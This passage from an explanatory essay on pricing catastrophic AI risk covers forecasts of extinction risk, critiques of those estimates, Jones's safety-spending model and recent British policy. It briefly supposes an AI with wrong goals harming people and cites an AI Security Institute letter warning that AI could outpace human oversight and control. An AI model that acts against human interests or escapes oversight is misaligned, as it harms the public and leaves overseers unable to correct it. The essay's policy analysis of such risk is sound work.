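The superforecasters' record on AI gives some reason to doubt their low figure. In the same tournament, they gave AI only about a 2 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached that standard in July 2025. But they could have underestimated what AI can do without underestimating the chance that it kills everyone.

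Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from thousands of past fires, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI and no accepted theory from which to calculate the odds. Shulman and Thornley admit that AI researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers to slightly different questions. Jones called the 1 and 2 per cent risks in *The A.I. Dilemma* "completely made up".

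*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that Jones and others assume an AI with the wrong goals would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have to harm or help them. Such an AI might gain from cooperating with people, as strong countries often gain from trading with weak ones. That would lower the risk, but the comparison offers little reassurance if the AI could do everything people do using fewer resources.

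These objections are strong against any precise spending figure but weaker as a case for spending nothing, because a government that ignores the risk in effect sets it at zero. Even someone who doubts every number in Jones's papers could think it reasonable to spend $10 billion on AI safety. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, that work is worthwhile if it removes about 3 per cent of the risk for one decade, even using the superforecasters' estimate of that risk.

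How much spending would reduce the risk is probably less certain than the risk itself. Jones assumed that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable danger, but he had no data from which to estimate this. Economists who studied emissions cuts could use known prices, such as that of a wind turbine, but nobody has a comparable price for a safer AI system. There may also be too few trained researchers to use 1 per cent of GDP well. Jones's very large percentages therefore reflect the value of survival more than the amount a government could usefully spend next year.

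### Official assessments without a price

The closest equivalent to the IPCC in AI is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by about thirty countries. It reviews the evidence on what AI can do, how it might cause harm and how well safeguards work. It leaves policy to governments and does not estimate the economic cost of a catastrophe. The Stern Review added an estimate of costs and benefits to the IPCC's science. No finance ministry seems to have commissioned anything similar on catastrophic risk from AI.

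Britain, where the Treasury's name gave Stern's findings much of their political weight, has come closest. On 8 June 2026 its Treasury and technology department launched a joint AI Economics Institute. According to HM Treasury and DSIT's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), the institute will study productivity, labour markets, firms and the distribution of income. It will consider both risks and opportunities under several scenarios, but the departments describe its subject as AI's economic impacts and say it will not set policy. A month later, according to Aldane's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, the Government Office for Science published five scenarios that officials can use to test their plans. In New Zealand, the Ministry for Regulation published *Artificial intelligence* (Le Quesne, Counsell and Sin, 2026), a review of research on AI's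 economic effects.

In July 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised a statement in which more than 200 people, including over a dozen Nobel laureates, asked governments to act on AI. The signatories called for the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI towards public benefit, according to SiliconANGLE's *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026). The statement's title, "We Must Act Now" (reported in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, 2026), would also fit the Stern Review's case for early action. Shulman and Thornley come closer to asking for an official costing, since they want governments to fund every measure against catastrophe that passes a cost-benefit test. To apply that test, a finance ministry would first have to estimate the risks and what each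 measure would achieve.

British officials have begun to describe the danger in strong terms. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript.

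Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and said he would seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also mentions £500 million in the Budget for cyber defence, testing advanced AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. One per cent of British GDP, the lower figure Jones thought justified in most of his cases, would be nearly £30 billion a year.

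Two weeks earlier, a committee of MPs had published one side of a cost-benefit calculation, the economic gains from AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion to Britain's output each year, making the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. On those figures, a one-year delay would cost about £380 billion over the decade. At Britain's official value of life, avoiding that loss would be worth as much to the public as cutting everyone's risk of death by about a quarter of a percentage point.

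The committee did not make that comparison. It listed ten gaps in Britain's rules, and the first was that the government had not defined which harms and levels of risk were acceptable.
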